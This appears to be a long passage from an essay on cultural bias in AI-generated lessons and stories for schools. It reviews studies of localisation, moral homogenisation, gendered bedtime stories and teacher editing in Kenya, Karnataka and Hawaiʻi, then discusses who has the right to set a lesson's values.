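*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer et al., 2026) offers wider but less direct evidence. It illustrates the problem with two ways of making a story about honesty Indian. In one, Biren stops for tea and a samosa after cricket practice and returns the extra change. The same story would work for Mark in Chicago if the details were changed to coffee, a sandwich and baseball. In the other, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai. He is tired and almost home when he sees that a passenger has left a bag behind, and he turns back to return it. In this version, his job and his city determine what he has to give up to be honest.

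Bhatt and colleagues had five older models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained software to identify the nationality from the story, and it did so almost perfectly for gpt-4o-mini's stories. Then they deleted the words most typical of each nationality. Once they had removed 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model, the software did no better than chance.

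The result suggests that most of the difference between countries lies in a few names, foods and places. But the software was trained on complete stories, so it may have relied on the names and not learned to use differences in plot. The researchers also compared the remaining wording. In gpt-4o-mini's stories on the same topic, overlap in four-word phrases was about 2.1% between nationalities and 2.5% within one. Nationality therefore made little difference to the wording, but two stories can share a plot without sharing phrases, so the figures are weak evidence about plots.

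### The lessons that readers and models draw

Wu and Piper tested whether models find the same range of lessons in a story as people do. They used software to translate plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into all 14 countries' languages. Three people read each of the 196 versions and each wrote its moral in a sentence, which gave 588 morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote one moral per version, or 392 in total, and five smaller models did the same task less well.

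The similarity test uses software that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two morals, their similarity is

> cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the sentences have little in common. These are the averages for pairs of morals about the same story:

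| Pair of morals | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two readers, same language | 0.43 |
| A reader and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A reader and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| Two readers, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

A model's moral for a story was typically closer to a reader's moral than a second reader's was, but the models' morals varied much less between languages than the readers' did. GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals for a Dutch detective novel. Readers of the novel wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake" and "Trust your gut, you may be right."

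The evidence that the models lost specifically cultural differences is weaker. Readers who shared a language disagreed almost as much as readers who didn't, so most of the variety came from individuals. Each model wrote only one moral per version, so the test can't distinguish a loss of differences between cultures from a loss of differences between people. Asking for several morals in each language would help.

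Wu and Piper also sorted the morals by ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as common to all cultures. People everywhere hold these values, in his theory, but rank them differently. GPT-4o did the sorting and could assign a moral several values or none:

| Value | What it covers | Readers | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety, order and stability | 17.3% | 44.9% | 24.0% |
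| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 16.2% | 42.9% | 33.2% |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and nature | 13.9% | 29.1% | 17.3% |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 12.9% | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Conformity | Obedience, politeness and restraint | 6.8% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 5.3% | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Achievement | Personal success | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
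| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Power | Status and control over people or resources | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | 1.2% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The values most common in the readers' morals were even more common in the models' morals. Part of the reason is that 36% of the readers' morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with under 3% of the models'. For example, a remark about an experienced person making a mistake is hard to match to any of the ten.

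The size of the gap also depends on which model sorts the morals. When Gemini sorted them, security appeared in 65% of the readers' morals and 73% of GPT-4o's, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 28. The gap between readers and GPT-4o on self-direction changed less, from 27 points to 23. Wu and Piper didn't have people check the labels. They may also have encouraged common values by asking the models to reflect values "widely accepted in your culture".

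Self-direction is the value in the table closest to individualism, and tradition is near the bottom. The stories about festivals came from a different task, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. Rettberg and Wigers let the model invent a plot for a nationality, while Wu and Piper gave it the plot of a novel to interpret. A model's output can favour tradition in one task and independence in the other, so it makes little sense to describe the model as having a single set of values.

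In a separate survey, people from the same 14 language groups read five of the stories and chose between pairs of morals. They preferred GPT-4o's moral to a human one in every kind of comparison, even when the human moral came from their own country. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred the one from their own country. Much of the preference for GPT-4o's morals may be due to polish, because the human morals came from paid volunteers on a survey website. A ministry that chose stories by popularity alone could therefore end up with a narrower range of lessons.

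Only two of the 14 countries, Brazil and Egypt, are clearly in the Global South, and each supplied one novel. The survey asked adults which moral suited a story, and a parent might answer differently if asked what her child should learn.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) covered far more of the Global South. The researchers, at the University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka, asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words with a clear moral. Each request named one of 12 narrators, such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher, and one of 35 countries, including Kenya, Ghana, India and Brazil. It also specified whether the story was for a daughter or a son. The researchers tried every combination five times and obtained 62,873 usable stories.

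They then counted words from published lists. In stories for sons, words for agency (initiative and getting things done) were 8.5% more frequent, and words for communion (warmth and care for others) were 6.7% less frequent. Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more frequent, and words for sociability were 14.4% less frequent.

Agency words rose and communion words fell for all 35 countries, though individual models sometimes reversed the pattern for particular countries. Agency words rose by less than 1% for the Philippines and by about 16% for Iran, while communion words fell by under 2% for India and by about 13% for Japan. These figures describe only how models responded to a country's name in an English request, not how Iranian or Japanese families treat their children. The request also told the model that "Our family descends from a rich culture in" the chosen country, which sounds like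 a family that has emigrated.

The difference in a single story is tiny. A 150-word story for a daughter contains about 4.8 agency words on average, and one for a son about 5.2. No parent would notice, but over a year of nightly stories a boy would hear about 150 more agency words than a girl. The gap was wider in some models. In stories by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models tested, the ratio of agency words to communion words was about 50% higher for sons than for daughters, compared with 16% across all the models.

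Counting words is also a weak way to measure how much initiative characters take. Three young Sri Lankan adults compared 50 pairs of stories and largely agreed with one another. Their judgements of warmth matched the communion counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect), but their judgements of initiative matched the agency counts only weakly (0.25). The study reasonably suggests that the models used warmer language for daughters, but it doesn't establish that sons heard about bolder characters. The researchers also didn't count the words in stories by human authors, which might show a larger gap.

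The padlock lesson's line about good daughters in the kitchen is much more blatant than the pattern that Muthukumarana and colleagues found. A teacher could delete the line in seconds, but she would need to read dozens of stories to see the pattern.

### Who has plans, and what "development" means

In the South African study described earlier, McKenna and Tshuma analysed the stories' plots as well as their depictions of hardship. They found that the stories tended to focus on women's feelings and relationships and on men's plans. Mothers wept and embraced their children, while fathers nodded quietly. In stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

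Some of the contrasts drawn between the stories are weaker than they look. In one ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi, a Zulu man, straightens his sheets, whispers encouragement to himself and steps outside with a notebook of hopes. In another, Schalk has a dated list of things to do before he starts university. Both are men, so gender can't explain the difference. But Mthokozisi's passage appears to continue the opening in which the character gets out of bed, while Schalk's appears to continue the one in which he collects his school-leaving certificate, and someone who has just finished school has more reason to list next steps. A fair comparison would use the certificate story for both characters.

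McKenna and Tshuma also asked the four chatbots four questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?" Pupils can learn values from the problem, cause and remedy that an answer presents, even though it has no hero. For example, a lesson about the railway that the British brought to Kisumu in 1901 could be accurate in every sentence whether it presented the railway as infrastructure that helped the region grow or as a means of carrying its crops away to the coast.

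The chatbots mostly gave the first kind of account, listing governance, infrastructure, skills and investment, and describing poorer countries by what they lacked. ChatGPT called the term "underdeveloped" problematic but kept using it. None of the answers included the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, and none mentioned *ujamaa*, Julius Nyerere's programme of cooperative socialism in Tanzania. The answers presented women mainly as a resource for economic growth.

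These omissions would matter in a social studies class, since a pupil can't weigh an explanation she has never seen. However, the evidence consists of 16 answers, one from each chatbot to each of four questions. Two of the questions used "underdeveloped" or "developing", so the chatbots were partly repeating the researchers' words. A short answer to a broad question will leave out most scholars from anywhere, and McKenna and Tshuma accept that the models can write about African thinkers when asked. A follow-up could check whether Kenyan textbooks mention Rodney when they cover the same questions.

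African thinkers also disagree with one another. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo wants less aid and more trade and private investment, a remedy that Nyerere would have disliked. A teacher who adds "African perspectives" to a lesson still has to decide which ones to include.

### Stereotype, sameness and conflict with a community

These results are evidence of different faults, though people often call them all cultural bias. A stereotype is a difference a model makes between groups, such as using warmer words for daughters. Sameness is a lack of variation where people would differ. A value conflict is a mismatch between a story and what a particular community wants its children to learn.

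| Study | Stereotype | Sameness | Conflict with a named community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rettberg and Wigers | National symbols such as fjords and olive trees | One plot for most countries | Not tested |
| Wu and Piper | Not tested | Similar morals in 14 languages | Not tested, though readers preferred the model's morals |
| Muthukumarana and colleagues | Different wording for daughters and sons | The same gender pattern for 35 countries | Not tested |
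| McKenna and Tshuma | Race and gender in stories | Similar answers from four chatbots | Argued by the researchers, with no community consulted |

Making stories more varied across countries can make stereotypes worse. If a company instructed its model to make Kenyan stories less like Norwegian ones, the model might add more villages, drums and wise grandmothers. Giving every country the same story would remove national stereotypes, but it would also remove all variation between countries.

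The last column is nearly empty because none of the researchers began with a community's own account of its values. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, comes closer by starting from three Indian traditions: a Rajasthani epic about a hero who protects cattle, classical Tamil poetry, and Bengali folk tales whose heroines are often morally ambiguous. Rathore compared 54 stories by Claude and Gemini with English translations of the originals. On average, the stories resembled their own tradition more than the other two. Rathore interprets the similarity among the generated stories as partial homogenisation, but didn't measure how similar the original texts were to one another.

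Stories that Rathore requested in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali scored as less faithful than those requested in English, but that may only be because the similarity software works best in English. Rathore also describes a larger study, TALES, in which 108 people from 71 Indian regions checked 540 generated stories and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. This is strong evidence that models get local life wrong. But a story can get a wedding custom wrong and still have a moral that local families like, and an old epic doesn't show what parents in Rajasthan want today.

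The parents, pupils and elders who met at the Kisumu school did make such a statement, and a teacher could compare Achieng's story with it. They wanted girls as well as boys to handle money, and children to contribute to the household, and Achieng does both by running the stall. But they never discussed whether a child should expect 50 shillings for being honest, so the teacher would have to go back and ask them.

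## What teachers change before a lesson is taught

The Kisumu teacher went back to the families about the 50-shilling reward because she noticed that the story gave pupils a reason to be honest, and she knew the families well enough to doubt that they would all like that. She also had time to ask them, and her school lets teachers change their materials. If any of these conditions had been missing, she would have read the story to the class as the model wrote it.

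People who worry about generated lessons often hope that teachers will correct them, and the specialists who tested the Ghanaian lesson planner called for this kind of oversight. To correct an unsuitable default, a teacher has to notice it, know what to put in its place, have time to fix it, and have permission to do so. If each step let through seven in ten of the defaults that reached it, she would correct 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of them. Training that raised her noticing to nine in ten would raise the total only to 31%.

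Some defaults also take far more work to remove than others. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, interviewed 30 teachers who often use AI, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. Messages to parents and ideas for activities needed only small edits. Teachers had to prompt repeatedly and rewrite to fix test questions at the wrong level and vague passages about local culture. They could not fix some gaps at all, because the tool didn't support a language, nobody had digitised the knowledge, or the company's rules blocked the question.

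Records from Tutoria, a feedback platform, give some idea of how often teachers edit AI-generated text. A model drafts a comment on a pupil's short answer, and the teacher accepts, edits or rewrites it. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts handled by 117 teachers, many of them Brazilian. The teachers accepted 78% unchanged. About half the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised roughly two-thirds of theirs. A few teachers handled most of the drafts, so some of those who never edited may have seen only two or three, while others may have read theirs carefully and been satisfied.

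When teachers edited, they mostly shortened the text, from 48 words to 41 on average, and they often replaced an explanation with a plain correction. This changes a teaching norm, because the pupil learns what is wrong but gets less help working out why.

### Shiksha Copilot in Karnataka

A lesson plan is much longer than a comment and takes more effort to check. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) examines a planning tool that 1,043 teachers used at 757 government schools in Karnataka, in southern India, between December 2024 and March 2025. Microsoft Research built the tool with the Sikshana Foundation, an Indian non-profit, and the state's education minister launched it, according to The Hindu's *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers* (2024).

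The tool combined GPT-4o with the state's textbooks for grades 5 to 10. It first drafted the learning objectives for a topic, and a curator with a degree in the subject corrected them. Some of the 23 curators were experienced teachers and others were still students. The model then wrote an English plan in blocks, such as an activity or a set of questions, and the curator rated and revised each block. Another model translated the finished plan into Kannada, the state's main language, for a Kannada-medium curator to correct. Teachers could then open the plan, usually on a phone, and change their own copy. The foundation also let 146 teachers use AI to rewrite plans or create new ones.

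Every plan followed the 5E model, in which the teacher engages pupils' interest, has them explore, explains the idea, has them apply it, and evaluates what they have learned. American science educators developed 5E in the 1980s, and Karnataka's education department now requires it. The state therefore chose the plans' learner-centred form, regardless of what GPT-4o would have written by default.

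The curators and teachers made very different numbers of changes:

| Who edited | What they had | Share they changed |
|---|---|---|
| English-medium curators | 7,744 blocks | 4.1% |
| Kannada-medium curators | The blocks of 26 translated plans | 94.4% |
| Teachers | 5,542 plans | 1.5% |

The Kannada curators' work is the best evidence for human checking. The translations were often too literal, and some used the wrong word, such as one for "glasses" instead of "mirrors". The curators knew the language and the textbooks' vocabulary, so they could find and fix these faults.

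In English, about 70% of the edits were to formatting, and curators changed the content of only about one block in 84. They changed the learning objectives more. For a topic on the reflection of light, the model generated three basic objectives, and the curator wrote seven, which covered curved mirrors and the images they form.

The low edit rate could mean that the English plans were very good or that the curators were lenient. Some curators changed nothing and one changed about 17% of the blocks, and the edit rate depended much more on the curator than on the subject. Only one curator reviewed each plan. The finished plan on reflection, which Dennison and colleagues reprint as a sample, still contains two physics mistakes. It places the angles of incidence and reflection in the same plane as the mirror's surface, but they lie in a plane perpendicular to it. It also lists shaving mirrors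 as a use for magnified real images, but a real image would show the face upside down. A curator passed these mistakes in a school subject with textbooks to check against, and an assumption about which parent earns the money would be easier to miss.

The teachers' 1.5% is also hard to interpret, because teachers in Karnataka produce plans partly to satisfy officials. Officials require the plans, and some insist on handwritten ones. One English teacher said that a lesson takes 10 to 15 class periods, yet she and her colleagues submit a single page and reuse the same plans every year. In interviews, experienced teachers described changing the plans in their heads, using ideas from colleagues, training and WhatsApp groups. Newer teachers followed the written plans more closely. Some unsuitable defaults probably never reached pupils, but the researchers didn't observe lessons, so the number is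 unknown.

The interviews hint at what teachers noticed. Dennison and colleagues sorted the comments on cultural relevance and bias into three groups: links to Karnataka, links to the immediate area, and a lack of global context. All three concern places rather than who has authority or what conduct is praised in a lesson.

#### Time saved and methods changed

The 406 teachers who completed surveys before and after the trial reported spending about two hours a week less on lesson planning, but there was no comparison group. The reported saving also looks high compared with the platform's records. Teachers created about five plans each, and a plan had previously taken them 45 to 90 minutes. Even at 90 minutes each, five plans would account for less than eight hours, while two hours a week over a ten-week term adds up to twenty hours. Teachers may have shared plans with one another or had less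 planning to do later in the school year. They clearly liked the tool, and they reported less stress.

Whether they taught differently is less certain. Teachers said they used more activities, and their mentors agreed. One social science teacher said lessons had previously been "just one way". Microsoft's *India's schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot* describes a class from an earlier test with 30 teachers, in which pupils mixed hibiscus juice with lemon juice and baking soda to see how its colour changed. The lesson needed no laboratory and used a flower the pupils knew.

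But teachers had been using the 5E format before the tool arrived, and those who liked the activities may have been more willing to talk about them. Staffing also limited what teachers could do. At one school, three teachers were covering seven classes, and data entry for the government took up teaching time. The study didn't measure what pupils learned, so it can't show whether the extra activities helped. If teaching did change, it moved towards the method the state had already chosen.

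### What Hawaiian teachers distrusted

Unlike Kannada, Hawaiian doesn't have tens of millions of speakers or a full set of school textbooks. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian culture and language, and 22 of them run immersion programmes, which teach mainly in Hawaiian. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos et al., 2025) surveyed 15 educators (*kumu* in Hawaiian) at schools with these programmes and interviewed four, asking how language models might help them plan computing lessons grounded in Hawaiian culture.

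Fourteen of the 15 kumu found it very or extremely challenging to find culturally relevant computing materials in Hawaiian, and one said that building a set of Hawaiian-based lessons with colleagues had taken about six weeks.

The kumu (teachers) distrusted chatbots mostly because of their sources. Much Hawaiian knowledge passes from elders by word of mouth or sits in a few Hawaiian-owned archives, and the kumu couldn't tell whether a chatbot's answer came from either. One thought that the books used to train the models came mostly from the mainland United States and had a colonised point of view. She had seen ChatGPT describe colonisation positively. Another kept getting phrases like "lush tropical paradise". A third worried that AI would misinterpret the culture and then become an authority on it.

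Still, most of the answers were less harsh than the quotation in the title. Twelve of the 15 would use a tool designed for Hawaiian immersion, and the other three were unsure. The kumu liked that it could save preparation time, draft lessons, and give substitutes and non-specialists some cultural background without adding to the work of Hawaiian teachers. This last use is risky because a substitute who needs the background is the least able to tell when it is wrong.

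*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which reports on design workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu, includes a short account of Captain James Cook written by ChatGPT. The account says that he was welcomed at first, that tensions grew, and that the visit "ended tragically with his death". It leaves out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of Hawaiʻi Island and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. A teacher could check every statement, find them all accurate, and still not realise that anything was missing.

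Mhasakar and colleagues warn that teachers from elsewhere may overlook such misrepresentation. But the kumu who objected to ChatGPT's view of colonisation was neither Hawaiian nor local. She had planned lessons with colleagues and learned from what elders had passed on, which suggests that newcomers can acquire the necessary knowledge if their school gives them people to learn from.

Hawaiʻi is part of a rich country and so outside the Global South, but it is still an informative case. Its teachers have an official duty to teach local culture, they use models trained on very little of it, and they work in a place where an outside power once suppressed the Hawaiian language. A lesson that fits American schools but leaves out local culture fails their requirements, so they have more reason than most teachers to look for faults in AI-generated lessons.

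The comparison has limits. Hawaiʻi's education department has approved Google's AI tools for its teachers, while a teacher in rural Kenya may pay for her own phone data. Hawaiian immersion schools also exist to revive an endangered language, which few schools in Karnataka or Kisumu are trying to do. A group of 15 people, some of whom had never used AI, can give reasons for distrusting it, but their answers can't reliably show how common that distrust is, even in Hawaiʻi.

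### Giving teachers feedback on culture

Software could point out cultural problems that teachers may miss. *LLMs to Support K–12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CulturAIEd, a tool built for this using the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini. The teacher enters a lesson and a description of the pupils. The tool scores the lesson on a rubric, proposes a basic and a more ambitious revision, and answers questions in a chat. The two revisions are meant to show the difference between adding a token reference and changing what pupils do.

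Four teachers, three in North America and one in East Asia, tried CulturAIEd in sessions of up to two hours. They adapted short lessons about AI, first without guidance, then with a printed-style checklist on culturally responsive teaching, and finally with CulturAIEd. They rated their confidence in spotting opportunities for cultural responsiveness at 3 to 5 out of 5 before the session, and all four rated it 5 afterwards.

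A confident teacher may check less, so confidence is the wrong thing to measure here. The teachers had also used the checklist and practised on two activities before they opened the tool, so they might have gained confidence without it. Nobody judged whether the revised lessons were better, and no pupils used them. Wang and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and warn that such a tool could produce clichés or turn cultural adaptation into a routine.

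One participant said of her efforts to connect lessons with pupils' lives, "I can just make assumptions." If she types those assumptions into CulturAIEd, the model will build on them and may add others. Another participant said that knowing his pupils meant sitting down with them and learning about more than their skin colour. CulturAIEd can save a teacher time on rewriting lessons, but she still has to get to know her pupils herself.

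### When suggestions change the writer

Teachers change the model's text, but the model's suggestions can also change what a person writes. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through a website for paid research participants. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one on a favourite food, one on a public figure, one on a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could ignore or accept with a keystroke.

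For Indian participants, the first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indian participants changed or deleted at least one suggestion they had accepted in 63.5% of their pieces, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Even so, about half of the text in the Indian pieces came from the model. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces, measured on the same kind of scale that Wu and Piper used for morals, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

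The researchers compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing to see which group's style had shifted. The Indians moved towards the Americans' unassisted style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the researchers don't report a test of whether the difference between them could be due to chance.

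The results for emails are more striking because the emails don't mention festivals or food that would reveal the writer's nationality. Software trained to tell Indian from American writers was right about 83% of the time for emails written without AI and 60% for those written with it, which is not much better than guessing. Correcting the Indians' grammar doesn't seem to explain why the two groups' writing became more similar, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both.

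Some of the losses were small details that a teacher might value. One participant who wrote without AI described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as a time when the family worships the goddess Lakshmi and honours cows. Another, who used AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but devoted much of the piece to gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". The researchers chose these examples from different people, so the contrast only illustrates the kind of change they found.

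None of the participants was planning a lesson, and a teacher who edits a finished draft may behave differently from someone who accepts a few words at a time. But teachers face a similar temptation to accept the AI's wording. The Indian participants finished 35% faster with suggestions, and each suggestion they accepted was fairly harmless on its own. A teacher in Kisumu who types "Otieno earns 50 shillings for" and accepts "tidying his room" has written part of the bedroom lesson herself, and when she rereads it she may think the accepted words were hers.

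### How far to rely on the teacher

Teachers are good at catching faults they can see on the page and know how to fix, such as bad Kannada or a price in dollars. They are unlikely to catch an omission in a subject they don't know well, or a fault that appears only across many lessons, such as the warmer wording in bedtime stories for daughters.

Teachers' checks are weakest where schools may need generated lessons most. An untrained teacher, or one covering a subject for an absent colleague, has more to gain from a ready-made plan but less knowledge to check it with. In Karnataka, newer teachers kept closest to the text. Curators can check a plan once for hundreds of teachers, but charitable grants paid for Karnataka's curators, and a ministry would have to fund both curators and any formal review itself. Teachers given a fixed script, like Taleemabad's in Pakistan, may notice a bad example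 but feel they aren't allowed to change it.

With a chat tutor, the teacher usually has nothing to edit before the lesson. If forty pupils work in pairs and each pair receives 15 replies, the tutor generates 300 replies in one lesson. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, and the pupils would already have read them. The teacher can write the opening prompt beforehand, as the teachers in Sierra Leone did, and look at a few conversations afterwards.

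Software might help a teacher choose which drafts to check. Borchers and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text alone which drafts a teacher would revise. Given one draft that a teacher had revised and one left unchanged, it ranked the revised one higher about 75% of the time, though with a wide margin of error. Because such a model learns from teachers' past revisions, it would be bad at finding an assumption that no teacher had ever questioned, even if it were good at finding long-winded replies.

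Even a teacher with the time and permission to edit a lesson removes only what she objects to. One of the Kisumu teacher's colleagues might read that a good daughter helps her mother in the kitchen, understand the norm it teaches, and leave the sentence in because she agrees.

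## Who has the right to set the values of a lesson

The colleague who leaves the kitchen line in can do so because nobody else reads the lesson before her pupils do. Whether she has the right to leave it in is a separate question. At least six parties could claim some say in what the lesson presents as good conduct:

| Claimant | Basis of the claim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The state | It funds public schools, sets the curriculum and may answer to voters | A government can use schools to serve itself or one group |
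| Parents | They raise the child and live with the results | Their child's classmates have other parents |
| The local or Indigenous community | Its language and customs die out if children don't learn them | Its leaders may not speak for all its members |
| Teachers | They have training and know the class | They teach as public employees, not as private moralists |
| The child | The lesson affects her own life | A young child can't yet judge many of the choices |
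| The company | It built the tool, and every model needs some default | Nobody chose it to decide what children should value |

These claims cover different parts of a lesson. A teacher is usually the best judge of whether her class should work in pairs, but that gives her no special authority over whether daughters should cook.

### What the treaties require

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) lists the aims of education. One clause calls for respect for the child's parents and for "his or her own cultural identity, language and values". It also calls for respect for the national values of the country where the child lives, those of any country the child comes from, and civilisations different from the child's own. Other clauses include respect for human rights and preparation for life in a free society, in a spirit that includes equality of the sexes.

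Almost every claimant can find support in that list, and the article doesn't rank the items. In 2001, the UN committee that monitors the treaty acknowledged that the aims may seem to conflict and recommended reconciling them through dialogue. This is sensible advice, but a teacher still has to decide whether to keep the kitchen line. The word "respect" is more useful here, because pupils can respect a view without agreeing with it. They can learn to respect a grandmother's views on marriage from a lesson that doesn't present those views as right.

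Article 13(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) gives parents a more specific guarantee. It protects their liberty to choose non-state schools that meet minimum standards, and to have their children's religious and moral education follow "their own convictions". The committee for that treaty said in 1999 that public schools may still teach ethics and the history of religions if they do it objectively. If they teach one particular religion as true, they must offer exemptions or alternatives.

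Letting parents withdraw a child works as a safeguard for a religion class on the timetable, because they know when it happens. It works badly for a value conveyed in the last line of a division exercise. A chat tutor makes withdrawal even harder, because the reply doesn't exist until the pupil asks for it. This liberty is therefore of little use to parents unless they have some way to see the material first. It also gives them no power to decide what other people's children read.

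Two other treaties are relevant to the Kisumu lessons. The UN convention on discrimination against women (1979) requires governments to eliminate stereotyped ideas of men's and women's roles in education, including by revising textbooks. The African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child (1990), which Kenya has ratified, lists children's duties as well as their rights, including duties to work for the cohesion of the family, respect their elders and help them in need. A problem about saving for a grandmother's medicine fits the charter better than one that praises Brian for needing nobody's help, but the kitchen line conflicts with the convention on women.

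Indigenous peoples can also appeal to a 2007 UN declaration, which recognises their right to establish and control schools that teach in their own languages. The Hawaiian educators who distrusted chatbots' sources could cite it, though unlike a treaty, it doesn't bind governments.

Treaties bind states, while the UN principles for business are voluntary for companies. A ministry that buys an AI tutor from a foreign company therefore still has treaty duties to the children who use it, regardless of the contract's terms.

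### Relativism and universalism

Some defenders of local control appeal to moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a society's norms. They argue that if a community expects daughters to do the cooking, its school should teach that norm, and outsiders have no right to object.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A girl in Kisumu belongs to a family, perhaps a church, a city, and a country whose constitution forbids sex discrimination, and relativism doesn't settle which of these is "her society". Even if it did, a majority's approval of a norm wouldn't show that the majority may impose it on a member who disagrees. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out a further problem in *Morality* (1972), which is that a rule against interfering with other societies is itself universal. Without that rule, the officials who wrote colonial curricula could reply that their own society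 approved of what they did.

In *Moral Relativity* (1984), the American philosopher David Wong adds to relativism the principle that people shouldn't impose on others what they can't justify to them. This principle, rather than relativism itself, gives a foreign company good reason for restraint toward a family's elders. It applies equally to the elders, who shouldn't impose on a daughter what they can't justify to her.

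Universalists hold that some moral claims apply to everyone, whatever the local custom. Even if they are right, and beating a child for a wrong answer is wrong everywhere, a company that bases its default on this view would still have to show that it knows the universal claims, that its model expresses them, and that it may teach them to other people's children. The evidence that models express them is poor, since defaults partly reflect what raters found familiar. Many choices in a lesson also have no universal answer, such as whether to pay a child for tidying a bedroom, where either choice is acceptable.

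The company has a good argument for some firm limits. It can't consult every village before releasing a model, and some governments would order lessons that teach contempt for a minority. A model that refuses to write them protects children when their own government doesn't. But this argument justifies only a short list of refusals. It doesn't justify preventing a school from changing the bedroom, the football or the line about managing without help, since those changes wouldn't harm anyone.

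### Sharing authority over a child's education

Gutmann (1987), an American political theorist, argues in *Democratic Education* that parents, citizens and professional teachers should share authority over schooling. She holds that citizens may vote for educational policies that others think mistaken, within two limits. Neither the state nor any group may use schools to stop children from thinking critically about different ways of living (nonrepression). Schools also may not exclude any child from an education that prepares them for citizenship (nondiscrimination).

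A school meeting in Kisumu could therefore vote for more stories about family duty, but not to remove every story in which a girl leaves for university, because pupils would then have no chance to consider that life. Under this theory, the bedroom lesson has no democratic support because no citizens chose its values, although a school could adopt it.

Religious parents may reply that weighing one's faith against the alternatives is itself a contested value. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism*, Galston (1995) similarly argues that a liberal state should protect diverse ways of life more than it promotes personal autonomy. Gutmann's best answer is that pupils will grow up to hold power over one another as voters, so they all need practice in judging views they don't share. That justifies some exposure to other views in class, but not a tutor that presses a seven-year-old to question her religion.

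In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg describes rights that adults must protect for a child until she is old enough to use them, such as the right to choose her own work. Parents violate such a right in advance if they close off the choice before she can make it. One line about kitchens closes off very little, but ten years of such lines, along with housework that leaves a girl no time for homework, could close off a great deal. The argument also counts against foreign defaults. A child in Kisumu whose tutor uses only English may lose the fluency in Dholuo, the Luo language, that she would need to live fully among her relatives.

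Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every future open. A child who tries a little of everything may never learn the violin well, or know a religion from the inside. This is a serious objection to demanding that children have as many options as possible, but not to a more modest version of Feinberg's view. On that version, schools should protect the abilities that most later choices depend on, such as reading, arithmetic and knowing that other people live differently, and leave parents free to raise their children within a tradition.

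*Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes two ways of wronging someone as a knower, and both give a reason to consult people whom officials often ignore. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. A ministry may be doing this when it trusts a consultant over a market trader on how children learn to handle money. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make their experience understood because their group had little part in forming the shared concepts. A rubric on "pupil agency" may contribute to this if it has no category for learning by helping one's grandmother.

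However, a fair hearing doesn't give anyone a veto, since a trader who is right about money may still be wrong about daughters. Communities also have prejudices of their own, and elders who complain that officials never listen to them may not listen to a twelve-year-old girl. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives her the right to express her views and have adults take them seriously according to her age and maturity, so she also has a claim to be heard at the school meeting.

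### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, with tutoring for over a million pupils. The company promised "curriculum-aligned" lessons, developed with the government and suited to local contexts. A longer version of the announcement, reprinted in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI Launch First Nationwide AI Powered Education System*, describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and promises frameworks for governance, auditing and safety.

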